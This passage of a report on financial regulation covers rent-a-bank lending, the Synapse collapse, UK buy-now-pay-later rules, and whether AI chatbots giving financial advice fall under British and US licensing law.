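2. A partner bank in a state with no cap approves the loan and pays out the money.
3. The online lender buys most of the loan from the bank soon afterwards.
4. The borrower keeps paying the rate the bank was allowed to charge.

The last step relies on the "valid when made" doctrine. If the interest was legal when the bank made the loan, selling the loan doesn't make the interest illegal. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has a regulation to this effect.

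Opponents call the arrangement "rent-a-bank" and say that the bank was never the "true lender". Shumaker's *The OppFi Decision and What It Means for Bank-Fintech Lending in Florida* describes two tests that courts use to identify the true lender. Some courts ask whose money was at risk (the predominant economic interest test), and others weigh all the circumstances. If the fintech firm is the true lender, the state's interest cap applies, the loan was illegal from the start, and "valid when made" offers no protection.

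In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, adopted a much simpler test, under which a bank was the true lender if the loan agreement named it as the lender or if it funded the loan. Eight state attorneys general sued, and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer said the rule allowed predatory lenders to exploit people, as Cadwalader's *Marketplace Lending Update #9* recounts. Congress repealed the rule in June 2021.

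A recent Californian case shows how much depends on the test. OppFi, an online lender, works with FinWise Bank in Utah, a state with no interest cap. California caps interest on certain consumer loans at 36 percent. Cobalt Intelligence's *OppFi Defeats DFPI in California True Lender Ruling*, a newsletter for lenders, describes the OppFi loans as $500 to $4,000 at rates of up to 160 percent. A $1,000 loan repaid in 12 equal monthly instalments would cost about $206 in interest at 36 percent and about $1,058 at 160 percent.

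California's financial regulator argued that OppFi was the true lender. It sought at least $100 million in penalties and compensation for about 38,000 borrowers, according to Business Law Today's *California Court Finalizes Summary Judgment in Favor of OppFi*. A Los Angeles court ruled for OppFi on 19 May 2026. The law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports in *California court issues final statement of decision rejecting DFPI true lender theory* (2026) that the judge found FinWise had not been a "dummy" lender when it made the loans. FinWise had approved the borrowers itself, lent its own money, kept a stake in the loans and audited OppFi's work.

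That stake was small, because OppFi bought 95 percent of each loan soon after FinWise made it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *California DFPI appeals trial court decision rejecting its true lender theory* (2026). On a $1,000 loan, FinWise would have $1,000 at risk on the first day and $50 after the sale. A court will probably find that FinWise is the lender if it looks at the first day, and that OppFi is if it looks at who stands to lose money over the life of the loan. Banks that used conduits had moved loans off their balance sheets and kept the risk, whereas here the bank's name stays on the loan and most of the risk goes to the fintech firm.

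The industry says these partnerships expand access to credit. That may well be true of borrowers whom ordinary banks turn down, although California's legislature had decided that its residents were better off without certain loans with interest above 36 percent. The regulator appealed the trial court's decision on 21 July 2026. That decision does not bind other Californian courts, but a published appellate decision could.

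Colorado took a different approach in 2023 by opting out of the rate privilege, as the 1980 law allows. The courts are still deciding whether the opt-out covers loans to Coloradans from banks in other states. A panel of the federal appeals court for the region ruled for Colorado in November 2025, but on 2 April 2026 the full court agreed to hear the case again, as reported in Congressional Research Service's *En Banc Tenth Circuit to Consider Scope of DIDMCA Opt-Out Provision* (2026). The panel's ruling no longer stands, and an injunction protects the banks in the meantime. According to American Banker's *Appeals court vacates Colorado 'rent-a-bank' ban on rates*, a decision is likely in the first half of 2027. If Colorado wins, its rate cap will apply to most loans to Coloradans from state-chartered banks elsewhere, even if the bank is plainly the true lender, so the state won't have to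 prove that a partnership is a sham.

### The collapse of Synapse

Fintech firms also use partner banks to offer accounts, because an app without a bank licence can't take deposits and has to place its customers' money with a bank. From 2014 a software company called Synapse opened bank accounts on behalf of about 100 such apps and their customers, according to Cravath (2024), the law firm for the trustee in Synapse's later bankruptcy. PYMNTS's *Trustee Report Sheds New Light on Synapse Bankruptcy* reports that Synapse had 2 million active users at one point.

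Much of the money was in pooled accounts, which a bank held "for the benefit of" many customers. The bank knew the total in the account, but Synapse's ledger recorded each person's share. This works if someone regularly checks the ledger against the bank's records. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, later accused Synapse of failing to make sure they matched.

Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. In May its partner banks reported that about $219 million of customers' money was frozen, according to Cravath's *Chapter 11 Trustee's Fifteenth Status Report* (2025). About 85,000 customers of one app, Yotta, said they could not get into their accounts. Customers of other apps also lost access.

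The trustee was Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the FDIC. Banking Dive reported that she initially found the banks held roughly $180 million for customers who were owed $265 million. She did not know whether transfers between the partner banks had contributed to the gap. Her later estimates put the shortfall at $65 million to $96 million. It seems to have existed before the bankruptcy. According to Cravath (2025), nobody had established its exact size or source because the records were too hard to reconcile and the bankrupt company had too little money to pay for the work.

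Deposit insurance did not help, because it covers bank failures and none of the partner banks had failed. McWilliams told regulators that many customers could not pay for food and basic living expenses, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report*. A company needed a licence to hold these deposits, but not to keep the only full list of who owned them.

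Customers have since received most of the $219 million, as PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal* reports, but the shortfall remains. The CFPB fined Synapse's estate only $1, because the fine's purpose was to let the bureau pay Synapse's customers from a fund for victims of financial misconduct. American Banker's *Synapse bankruptcy dismissed, CFPB may start paying victims* gives the fund's unallocated balance as $118.9 million, which would cover even the highest estimate of the shortfall. The court then dismissed the bankruptcy case. The bureau said it still intended to pay, but some observers doubted it would.

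Regulators were still dealing with Synapse's partner banks in July 2026, when Lineage Bank agreed to a consent order with the FDIC, according to PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026). Regulators can discipline a partner bank because it has a licence it could lose. That gives banks a reason to check the software companies they work with, though evidently not a strong enough one before 2024.

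### Buy-now-pay-later in Britain

British buy-now-pay-later lenders needed neither a partner bank nor a licence of their own. Consumer credit normally requires authorisation, but interest-free credit repaid within 12 months in no more than 12 instalments was exempt. The exemption suited small everyday arrangements, such as a tradesman letting a customer pay a bill in stages. The FCA's *PS26/1* (2026) calls the buy-now-pay-later product deferred payment credit.

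Buy-now-pay-later turned this into a large business. A customer might buy a £120 coat online and pay £40 a month for three months. The lender pays the shop at once, minus a fee. Because the shop bears the cost, the customer pays no interest and the loan fits the exemption. The market grew from £60 million in 2017 to over £13 billion in 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *Buy Now, Pay Later* (2026).

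In February 2021 Christopher Woolard, a former interim head of the FCA, published a review of consumer lending for the regulator's board that called for urgent regulation of buy-now-pay-later loans. Lenders did not have to check whether customers could afford the loans, and customers could run up debts with several lenders at once. The Woolard Review reported that more than one in ten buy-now-pay-later users at one major bank were already in arrears. This is a warning sign, but the loans may not have caused the arrears.

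The FCA could not act on the review by itself, because the Treasury decides which activities need authorisation. The government was still consulting on the change in late 2024, according to Wiggin's *Buy Now Pay Later* (2026). It made the law on 14 July 2025, and the FCA published its final rules on 11 February 2026. Regulation began on 15 July 2026, according to the FCA's *Regulating Buy Now Pay Later (BNPL)*. The process took about five years and five months, including four years and five months before there was a law.

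Lenders now need authorisation to make buy-now-pay-later loans, as Reed Smith's *FCA confirms final rules for regulation of buy now pay later sector* (2026) explains. They must check affordability and follow the Consumer Duty, and customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Payment Expert's *UK BNPL regulation* (2026) puts the number of adult users at 11 million.

The new law applies when the lender and the shop are different companies. It also applies when the lender becomes the legal seller of the goods, so lenders cannot avoid the law by restructuring in this way. A shop that offers its own interest-free instalments is still exempt. A large online retailer could therefore lend to its customers without authorisation if it has enough cash to wait for payment.

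The delay arguably did some good. Buy-now-pay-later competed with credit cards, and for many people it was cheaper. Someone who spreads £300 over three equal monthly payments would pay about £12 in interest on a card that charges 2 percent a month, and nothing with an interest-free lender. New firms could enter the market without first paying for authorisation, and the government had time to see how people used the product. If it had imposed the full rules for ordinary loans in 2021, some of these firms might never have started.

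But five years is a long time for that, and the saving went to customers who paid on time. Those who borrowed more than they could afford had no ombudsman to turn to. The government could have required affordability checks and given customers access to the ombudsman much earlier, and left other duties until it knew more. If most lenders stay in the market now that the rules apply, it will be harder to argue that competition needed the exemption for so long. But firms that grew large during the delay can spread the cost of compliance over millions of customers, so their survival would be weak evidence that a new firm could still get started.

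## General-purpose chatbots and financial advice in Britain

British law clearly exempted buy-now-pay-later lenders until it changed in 2026, but people disagree about whether it already covers AI chatbots that answer questions about money. A saver can ask ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini which pension or fund to choose, and may get the name of a product and reasons it suits her. A human adviser who gave that answer for a fee would need authorisation. The FCA says general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, but tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

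### When an answer counts as advice

The rules on investment advice cover only advice about a particular investment of a listed kind, such as a named fund, a company's shares or a personal pension. General statements about types of investment fall outside them. Applied to a chatbot, the rules give roughly these results:

| What the chatbot tells a saver | Likely position |
|---|---|
| How an index fund works | Information |
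| People of her age often hold more in shares than in cash | General, because it names no investment |
| The charges of two named funds, side by side | Information, unless the comparison steers her to one of them |
| Fund A is a better buy than fund B | Advice on a particular investment |
| Fund A suits her because she retires in 20 years and has no debts | A personal recommendation |
| Bank C pays the best rate on savings | Outside the investment advice rules, which leave out ordinary cash deposits |

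The answer that mentions her retirement is the clearest case. Aveni, which sells AI software to financial firms, notes that under FCA guidance a recommendation can count as personal if it presents a particular investment as suitable for the customer or is based on her circumstances. A chatbot can make the second kind as soon as a user has described her finances.

Since 2018, most authorised firms have needed permission for investment advice only when they make a personal recommendation. The Treasury narrowed the definition for these firms so that they could offer more guidance, but kept a wider one for unauthorised businesses, which covers advice on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. A chatbot's statement that fund A is a better buy than fund B may therefore meet this part of the test even if the chatbot has no information about the user.

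Many conversations will be harder to classify than the table suggests, because an AI system can move very quickly from information to a recommendation, as Davies notes in *Agentic AI, financial advice and the regulatory boundary*. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Mills said that ongoing recommendations that adapt to the user may also start to look like regulated advice. A human adviser usually knows when she is about to recommend something and can stop, but a chatbot's maker has to train it to stop and cannot be sure it will do so for every wording of a question.

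Anyone who wants to give up a guaranteed workplace pension worth more than £30,000 must first take advice from an authorised adviser, even if a chatbot has recommended the move. But many people have pensions without guarantees, and they can move those on a chatbot's suggestion alone.

### Whether the maker is in the business of giving advice

A recommendation on a listed product needs a licence only if someone gives it by way of business. Three of the factors in the FCA's guidance, continuity, scale and commercial purpose, count against the makers of chatbots, because the chatbots answer questions all day, a great many people use them, and the makers sell subscriptions. The factor most in the makers' favour is proportion, since questions about investments are a small share of what people ask.

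A chatbot that rarely recommends investments can still make many recommendations. If it answered 5 million questions a day from British users and recommended a named investment in one of every 500 answers, it would make 10,000 such recommendations a day. An advice firm making ten recommendations every working day would need about four years to make as many.

For investments, though, the regulated activity must itself amount to a business, and the law does not settle whether giving advice through a general-purpose chatbot meets that test. The chatbot's maker can argue that its business is selling a general tool and that any advice is incidental. The FCA could reply that 10,000 recommendations a day to paying customers are a business, whatever else the company sells.

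The makers' position would weaken if they earned money from the recommendations. Mills lists referral arrangements, paid placement and preferential routing among the commercial models that may develop. If a pension provider paid £50 for every customer a chatbot sent it, the chatbot's maker could hardly call the recommendation incidental. The maker might also be arranging deals, which is another regulated activity, or breaking the rules on financial promotions, which restrict who may encourage people to invest. Mills had not seen technology firms trying to make financial services a core business, but he warned that these arrangements could become established before anyone adapted the rules.

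The adviser is easier to identify when a saver uses the model maker's own chatbot, because one company supplies both the model and the app. The company can argue that the saver is only using software, like a spreadsheet, but people do not normally get fund recommendations from a spreadsheet. Some makers could also try to rely on the exclusions for overseas businesses.

Responsibility is less clear if another company uses the same model in an app it sells as a pension adviser. On the FCA's view, that company would probably need authorisation and the maker of the general chatbot would not, even if both products gave the same saver the same answer. The definition of advice does not depend on what a tool was built for, so the FCA's distinction makes most sense as a view about the business test, because a company that sells a pension adviser app is plainly in the business of advice.

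### Fatchett's challenge to the FCA

In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, an article for the trade journal Professional Adviser, Gareth Fatchett disputes the FCA's published position that people who use general-purpose models are not receiving regulated financial advice. He notes that the FCA has acknowledged that consumers use the models to make investment decisions, and has warned that the answers may be misleading, inaccurate or out of date. To test the FCA's position, he and his colleagues asked several widely available models for specific financial advice.

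An experiment like this can show what the models will write. If an answer names a fund and describes it as suitable for the user, it is advice in substance, and it is hard to maintain that no user ever receives any. But the experiment can't show whether the maker is acting by way of business, because that depends on the company's activities as a whole and not on any one answer. This is probably the largest of the "genuine legal complications" that the article acknowledges. The breach Fatchett suspects is arguable, but "obvious" is too strong. The FCA's position is also less secure than it sounds, because it seems to rest almost entirely on a business test that nobody has applied to a product like this.

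The remedy depends on who is right. If the FCA is right, chatbots fall into an unforeseen gap in the law, and only the Treasury can close it, by changing the list of regulated activities. If Fatchett is right, the law already covers at least some of what the chatbots do, and the FCA is choosing not to enforce it. The makers could then be prosecuted if the FCA changed its mind, and might protect themselves by having their models refuse all questions about investments. That would make some savers safer but deprive others of the only help they had.

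### Targeted support and the complaint from licensed firms

Mills reports that regulated firms feel restricted from offering the kind of personalised support that unregulated AI platforms can give. He calls this regulatory arbitrage. The law allows licensed advice firms to make personal recommendations, but they must establish that each one is suitable and accept responsibility for it, which makes the advice too expensive for many people with modest savings.

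Since April 2026 firms have had a cheaper option in targeted support, which lets them make suggestions about pensions and investments to groups of similar customers. The FCA contrasts it with individual advice, which it describes as often expensive. An invented example shows how it works:

1. The firm defines a group, such as people in their thirties who have more than £10,000 in cash and no expensive debts.
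2. It decides in advance what to suggest to that group, perhaps a cheap fund that holds a mix of shares and bonds.
3. It checks whether a particular customer belongs to the group.
4. If she does, it gives her the group's suggestion.

Suppose this customer plans to buy a house next year. A fund that can fall in value is a bad place for her deposit. A chatbot can change its answer if she mentions the house, whereas the firm's suggestion stays the same unless the firm asked about house purchases when it defined the group. The firm could add such questions, but each one makes the groups smaller and the service more like the individual advice it was meant to replace.

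The licensed service is therefore less personal than the unlicensed one, although its customers can complain to an ombudsman and the firm behind it must hold at least £500,000 in capital. For firms that want to deliver targeted support through AI, *Agentic AI for Scaling Targeted Support* (Cummins, 2026) proposes adding a set of specialised agents around the chatbot that talks to customers. One would govern how the firm sorts customers into groups, another would look for signs that a customer is vulnerable, and others would manage the system's knowledge, keep an audit trail and monitor whether the service stays within its permitted limits. The proposal is a conceptual framework and doesn't show that such a system would work, but it suggests what a careful firm might have to build before it could compete with a chatbot that has none of these controls.

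The firms' complaint has some merit. PIMFA, which represents wealth managers and advice firms, responded to the Mills Review by asking for a level playing field, according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. Regulators could create one by putting duties on the chatbots or by removing some of the firms' duties. Mills leaves room for the second option. He thinks the FCA should reconsider whether to let firms use AI in a more individual way if it becomes more capable and makes fewer errors.

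### How many people ask chatbots about money

Mills commissioned a survey because there was little evidence of what consumers wanted from AI in finance. The research firm Yonder questioned 5,026 British adults with bank accounts through an online panel between 21 and 29 April 2026. It set quotas for characteristics including age, ability to use the internet, and some related to income, such as housing tenure. An online panel still leaves out people who are never online, so the survey may overstate AI use across the population.

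Of the 92 percent of respondents who had done something with their personal finances, such as budgeting or investing, 16 percent had used AI to help, or about 15 percent of everyone surveyed. Use was higher for difficult decisions. Twenty percent of people who reviewed their investments used AI, compared with 7 percent of those who dealt with bills and subscriptions.

By comparison, only about 9 percent of adults receive traditional financial advice in a year. Most AI users asked it to summarise, explain or compare things, which would count as guidance, so the figures don't establish that AI advises more people than advisers do. The 9 percent also comes from a different survey, carried out in 2024. The figures do show that many people have tried a free substitute for a service most have never bought.

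In the Review's detailed results, 26 percent of people agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial "information or advice", and 36 percent disagreed. Among people who already used AI for financial services, 57 percent agreed. The Review's summary describes the 26 percent, its best-known figure, as the share of people who trust general-purpose tools for financial advice. That share could include people who trust a chatbot to explain what an index fund is but wouldn't let it choose their pension.

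There is better evidence that consumers misunderstand their legal position. In the survey, only 40 percent of respondents knew that someone who used a general-purpose AI service for financial advice would have no formal route to compensation if something went wrong. The rest thought there was some protection or did not know. In the FCA's own focus groups in London and Leeds that March, many participants assumed that safeguards were already in place.

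A second FCA survey, conducted on 24 July, covered 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them, a group more likely to act on a chatbot's answers. EconoTimes reports that about 80 percent of the less experienced investors had used AI to help with investing, and that 44 percent of younger respondents wrongly believed AI-generated financial information was regulated. Because everyone surveyed was already interested in investing, the results are a poor guide to young adults in general. Even so, AI use was widespread among the people who most needed a licensed adviser's protection, and many of them thought they had that protection.

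These surveys measured use and beliefs, but not whether the chatbots' answers were right or whether anyone gained or lost money by following them. A more useful study would present the same invented clients to several chatbots and to licensed advisers, have experts grade the recommendations without knowing their source, and estimate what each mistake would cost. Researchers would have to repeat it often because the models change every few months. Without such figures, regulators know that many people rely on chatbots but not how much this helps or harms them.

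### Is wider access worth the lost protection?

The case for leaving chatbots alone is that most of their users would otherwise get no advice. Mills thinks personalised recommendations from general-purpose models could help people who can't get traditional advice and who gain little from targeted support. Savers hold about £300 billion in low-interest accounts, and an extra percentage point of interest would earn them £3 billion a year. Only 35 percent of adults hold investments. Among adults with £10,000 or more that they could invest, 61 percent keep at least three quarters of it in cash.

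The head of behavioural finance at Oxford Risk, quoted in International Adviser, said the advice gap "will not be closed by giving everyone a plausible-sounding chatbot". He thinks AI will improve results only if it is built around a real understanding of the client. His firm has an interest in saying so, since it sells software that assesses clients, but the point is sensible, because a person who doesn't know which facts matter may not tell the chatbot that she plans to buy a house.

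The main question is how often the chatbots are wrong. Suppose 1,000 savers each have £10,000 in cash and follow a chatbot's suggestion. Those who get a good suggestion gain £300 in the first year, and those who get a bad one lose £5,000.

| Bad suggestions (invented figures) | Total gains | Total losses | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in 1,000 | £294,000 | £100,000 | £194,000 gain |
| 60 in 1,000 | £282,000 | £300,000 | £18,000 loss |

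With 20 bad suggestions, the savers are much better off as a group, but 20 of them have each lost half their money and have no ombudsman to complain to. Repaying them in full would cost £100,000. If the other 980 paid for this out of their gains, each would give up about £102 and still come out about £198 ahead. In this example, savers can have both access and compensation. Access is a reason to avoid expensive rules, but a much weaker reason to have no rules at all.

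Much of the benefit may not require a change in the law. Telling someone to move her cash to a savings account with a better rate is not regulated investment advice, and neither is explaining that inflation erodes the value of cash or that many people use index funds. A chatbot could do a lot for the savers who hold the £300 billion without naming a fund. If chatbots stop short of recommendations, savers lose the benefits of help with picking a particular investment, which is also where a mistake can cost the most.

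This doesn't entirely answer the access argument, because some people won't act on general guidance. They want someone to tell them what to do, and a chatbot that gives only generalities may not help them. Aveni warns that if regulators draw the boundary too widely or too early, firms may also struggle to use AI to provide cheaper support. That risk is real for a licensed firm still deciding whether to build such a service.

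Users who lose money may have some recourse under general consumer law. In a 2025 paper cited by Mills, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes this law as technology-neutral but says its effectiveness can depend on context. A saver would have to bring a claim herself and deal with arguments about what the company promised and whether she should have relied on it. The ombudsman exists largely because few people with small losses will do that.

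### The FCA's response to the Mills Review

The FCA uses its perimeter report to recommend changes in the law to the government and Parliament. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the March 2026 edition concentrated on technological change, AI-driven business models and gaps that expose consumers to harm. The FCA was therefore watching the issue before Mills published his review on 6 July.

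Mills concluded that the activity-based test was broadly sound because it covers a regulated activity whatever technology a firm uses. He worried that companies outside the perimeter would increasingly influence people's financial decisions without clearly performing any listed activity. He recommended that the FCA consider a review of general-purpose models within three to six months, a period ending on 6 January 2027. The review would cover how people use the models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and the risks of harm and regulatory arbitrage. Lawyers would examine how the advice boundary works in a conversation and how the business test applies to a general-purpose tool. The FCA would then amend its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or change nothing. Mills also proposed new powers for the FCA in the longer term.

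The FCA gave its main response on 19 October, when its chief data, information and intelligence officer, Jessica Rusu, spoke at a Bloomberg event. In the speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, Rusu (2026) said the FCA was building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its existing work. EconoTimes, which reported this, does not identify the seventh or say whether the perimeter review has begun.

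Her remarks suggest that the FCA does not expect to ask for a wider perimeter soon. Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear. Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI despite its risks. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) quotes her as calling this the "appropriate proportionate response".

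Rusu asked the makers of general-purpose tools to attach "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to financial information and advice, but the FCA set no deadline. Disclaimers cost little and could correct the mistaken belief that AI answers are regulated, if people read them. They would not give anyone compensation or make the answers more accurate. They are also unlikely to settle the legal question, because a company that recommends a fund as suitable for a customer has still recommended it, even if it adds a disclaimer.

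The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) also gives examples of good and poor practice for firms that use AI. The examples draw on the FCA's supervision and on its AI Lab, where firms can test products. They cover topics such as testing results for different groups of customers and deciding who is responsible for a system. They add no new requirements, and a company that the FCA doesn't regulate can ignore them.

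### AI agents and the November expectations

The FCA took a firmer line on AI agents. It first joined the other members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in a statement on personal AI agents, which act for an individual consumer. The other members regulate competition, data protection and communications. A personal agent can concern all four regulators. For instance, one that finds a loan may handle private data, favour certain lenders and arrange credit within a few minutes.

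On 24 November the FCA set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) describes the regulator's main concern as agents that go beyond providing information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. The FCA said that a business cannot avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider, and that it would, if necessary, use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without authorisation.

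The FCA's list of activities that may require authorisation includes payment services, credit broking, financial promotions and financial advice. The FCA acknowledged that the questions can be complex, particularly when a language model relies on personalised context, as an ordinary chatbot does when it remembers a user's salary and mortgage from earlier conversations. The FCA did not withdraw its view that general-purpose chatbots are outside its remit, but the two statements are hard to reconcile. A chatbot that recommends a fund based on what it remembers about a customer looks much like the services the FCA warned about on its November page, even if it can't place the order.

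Authorised firms received different instructions. As Mills expected, they remain responsible for AI systems they buy from other companies and must understand how much autonomy each system has. They should also prepare for customers who send agents to deal with them. A bank, for example, needs to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept a payment it orders. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reported on 30 November that the FCA wanted clear limits on agents to protect consumers.

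The FCA expects some agents to need authorisation at launch and others to need it later as they change. It plans to keep assessing them and to hold a policy exercise with firms and technology providers. Keeping these assessments current will be demanding, because the maker of a chatbot can add memory, a link to a bank account or a payment tool in a routine update, whereas a lender or an advice firm usually knows when it is starting a new line of business. If the FCA looks at the product once a year, customers may have used it for months before anyone notices that it needs a licence.

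## Whether a chatbot is an investment adviser under US law

In the United States, the argument over chatbots and investment advice is about the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The Act requires most people and firms paid to advise others on securities, such as shares, bonds and funds, to register with the SEC or a state. Advisers are fiduciaries, so they must put their clients' interests ahead of their own and disclose any conflict between the two. Registered advisers must also keep records and show them to inspectors.

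On 15 May 2026, OpenAI began letting some American ChatGPT subscribers link their bank and brokerage accounts to the chatbot. Suppose a subscriber links a credit card on which she owes $9,000 and an account that holds $24,000 of her employer's shares and $16,000 in an index fund. She asks what she should sell to clear the debt, and ChatGPT tells her to sell $9,000 of her employer's shares. A person who gave such advice as a paid business would normally have to register as an investment adviser.

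### What ChatGPT does with linked accounts

According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), users connect their accounts through Plaid, a company that passes data from banks to apps. ChatGPT can then see their balances, transactions, investments and debts. It can also remember what they mention in conversation, such as a plan to buy a car. OpenAI first offered the service only to Pro subscribers, then added the cheaper Plus plan in June. The current help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, also lists users of the free version.

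The launch post shows two answers to the same request for help with saving more. Without linked accounts, ChatGPT suggests general habits, such as waiting 48 hours before a large purchase. With linked accounts, it uses the roughly $1,620 the user spent on dining in a little over three months to propose a cap of $450 a month, and it finds possible savings of about $705 a month across all categories. Neither answer mentions securities, so neither would make anyone an investment adviser, but the second is written for one person. Robinson (2026), Plaid's chief technology officer, promotes this feature in *What ChatGPT’s new experience signals for digital finance*, describing the answers as going "beyond generic guidance".

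The help page does offer some help with securities, including reviews of how a user has divided her portfolio. It also has a list of disclaimers. ChatGPT is not a fiduciary, a registered investment adviser or a broker, its responses are "for informational and planning purposes only", and the Finances feature cannot trade or move money. (Other companies' apps can connect to ChatGPT and place orders, which raises separate questions about brokers.)

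As in Britain, a disclaimer that ChatGPT is not a registered adviser is accurate but doesn't settle the legal dispute, which is about whether OpenAI should be registered.

OpenAI restricts its customers more tightly than itself. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to build or offer AI tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The 2025 wording, which the law firm Baker Donelson quotes, banned providing such advice but didn't mention tools for others. The new wording clearly allows a subscriber to ask about her own shares, but it may not allow a start-up to sell a share-picking app built on OpenAI's model. OpenAI can offer its own finance product without contradicting this policy only if it thinks the product's answers don't require a licence.

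### The three parts of the definition

US law defines an investment adviser as a "person" who advises others about the value of securities or about buying or selling them, does so for compensation, and is in the business of doing so. A company counts as a person in law but an AI model does not, so the adviser, if there is one, would be the company that provides the chatbot, such as OpenAI.

Telling the subscriber to sell her employer's shares is advice about securities, but telling her that 60 percent of her investments are in one company, and that this is risky, is a less clear case. Under guidance that SEC staff issued in 1987, which is broader than the British rules, advice can qualify even if it names no particular security.

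The 1987 guidance counts any economic benefit as compensation and does not require a separate fee for the advice. When the finance feature launched, users needed a Pro subscription at $100 a month, according to Hall of 9to5Mac. OpenAI would have struggled to argue that none of that money paid for the feature. Now that free users have it too, OpenAI can argue that subscribers pay for other things and get the financial answers free. That is a better argument than it had in May, though a court might well decide that a subscription pays for everything the subscriber uses.

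The business test is the most open to dispute. According to SEC staff, a company can meet this test by giving specific advice on more than rare and isolated occasions, even if advice is not its main activity. OpenAI says more than 200 million people ask ChatGPT about money every month. If one in a thousand of them received a recommendation to buy or sell a particular security, that would be more than 200,000 people a month.

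OpenAI can argue, as AI companies can in Britain, that investment questions are a small part of what a general-purpose model answers. That argument is weaker for a product that has its own finance page and displays the user's shareholdings. Congress also listed professions that may give investment advice when it is solely incidental to their work. The list includes lawyers, accountants, engineers and teachers, but not software companies.

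On the staff's reading, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it is not an investment adviser when ChatGPT tells a paying user which of her shares to sell. It could either claim an exclusion that Congress wrote for publishers or persuade a court that the staff's reading is wrong.

### Newsletters and *Lowe v. SEC*

The Act excludes the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The Supreme Court interpreted this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm after his convictions for offences including misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing investment newsletters, one of which recommended particular shares and had as many as 19,000 subscribers, and the SEC sued to stop him.

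Lowe won. The majority held that Congress had meant to regulate people who give personal advice to clients, and that Lowe's newsletters fell within the exclusion as long as his communications with subscribers stayed "entirely impersonal". The opinion can be read as setting three conditions:

- The advice is general, and the publisher does not tailor it to any client's portfolio or needs.
- The publication is genuine, with disinterested commentary instead of promotion for shares the publisher wants to push.
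- It comes out regularly, and the publisher does not time issues to particular market events.

Neither Lowe's record nor the quality of his recommendations mattered under this test. A subscriber who lost money on one of his picks had received the same newsletter as everyone else and had to judge for herself whether the share suited her.

Some chatbot answers could meet the first condition. If a user asks whether a company's shares look expensive without saying anything about herself, the reply resembles a newsletter article. Chatbot answers fit the third condition less well, because ChatGPT writes a new answer whenever someone asks instead of publishing regular issues. A court might overlook this, since the condition was meant to exclude people who send out tips to move the market.

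The answer about the employer's shares fails the first condition because ChatGPT based it on the user's holdings and debt, and the next user would get a different answer. OpenAI could still argue that *Lowe* was about personal relationships, in which a client trusts an adviser who has taken charge of her affairs, and that nobody has such a relationship with software. The user supplied the data and can ignore the answer, as she could with an online retirement calculator.

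This is OpenAI's best argument on the exclusion, but it probably fails. A calculator applies a formula the user can inspect to numbers she has typed in, whereas ChatGPT reads her accounts, stores her goals, selects the relevant facts and recommends a sale in ordinary language. If that is impersonal, the word covers almost anything a company can automate, and a human adviser could avoid the Act by having software write the letters she sends to clients.

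### What *Amah* means for the SEC's reach

For decades, courts generally deferred to a regulator's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires judges to interpret such statutes themselves. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, applied this rule to the definition of an investment adviser in *U.S. Sec. & Exch. Comm’n v. Amah* (2026).

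Evarist Amah raised money from members of his religion for an investment programme. In June 2018 he sent them a report that valued it at $439,751. He had approved a statement that put the account at $10,369 two months before the date of that valuation. The trial judge found that he had committed fraud and had also broken the Advisers Act. The evidence for the Advisers Act finding was incomplete, because the SEC had not shown that these investors paid Amah for advice or that he expected them to. He had expected fees only from other clients.

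The judge filled the gap with the SEC's 2011 view that someone who receives compensation from any client is an adviser to all of them, including those who pay nothing. On 24 February 2026 the Second Circuit set aside the Advisers Act finding because the SEC had given no argument for its view beyond the fact that it held it, which is not enough after *Loper Bright*. The judges called the question "novel and important" and sent it back to the trial court. They left the fraud findings in place because the rules against securities fraud apply whether or not the fraudster is an adviser.

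Amah's case is relevant to ChatGPT because OpenAI also has both paying and free users. On the SEC's view, if subscriptions make OpenAI an adviser to its paying users, it is an adviser to its free users too. If the courts reject that view, the Act might protect a subscriber who pays $20 a month but not a free user who gets the same answer to the same question, even though the unprotected users would tend to be those least able to absorb the loss from a mistake.

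The ruling sets no precedent, and the court said it might end up agreeing with the SEC. Lawyers writing in Law360 interpret it to mean that courts can no longer treat the SEC's reading of an ambiguous statute as controlling. The same would apply to the 1987 guidance on compensation and business, on which much of the case against OpenAI depends. The SEC could still win by showing that its reading fits the words of the Act, but OpenAI has plenty of money for appeals.

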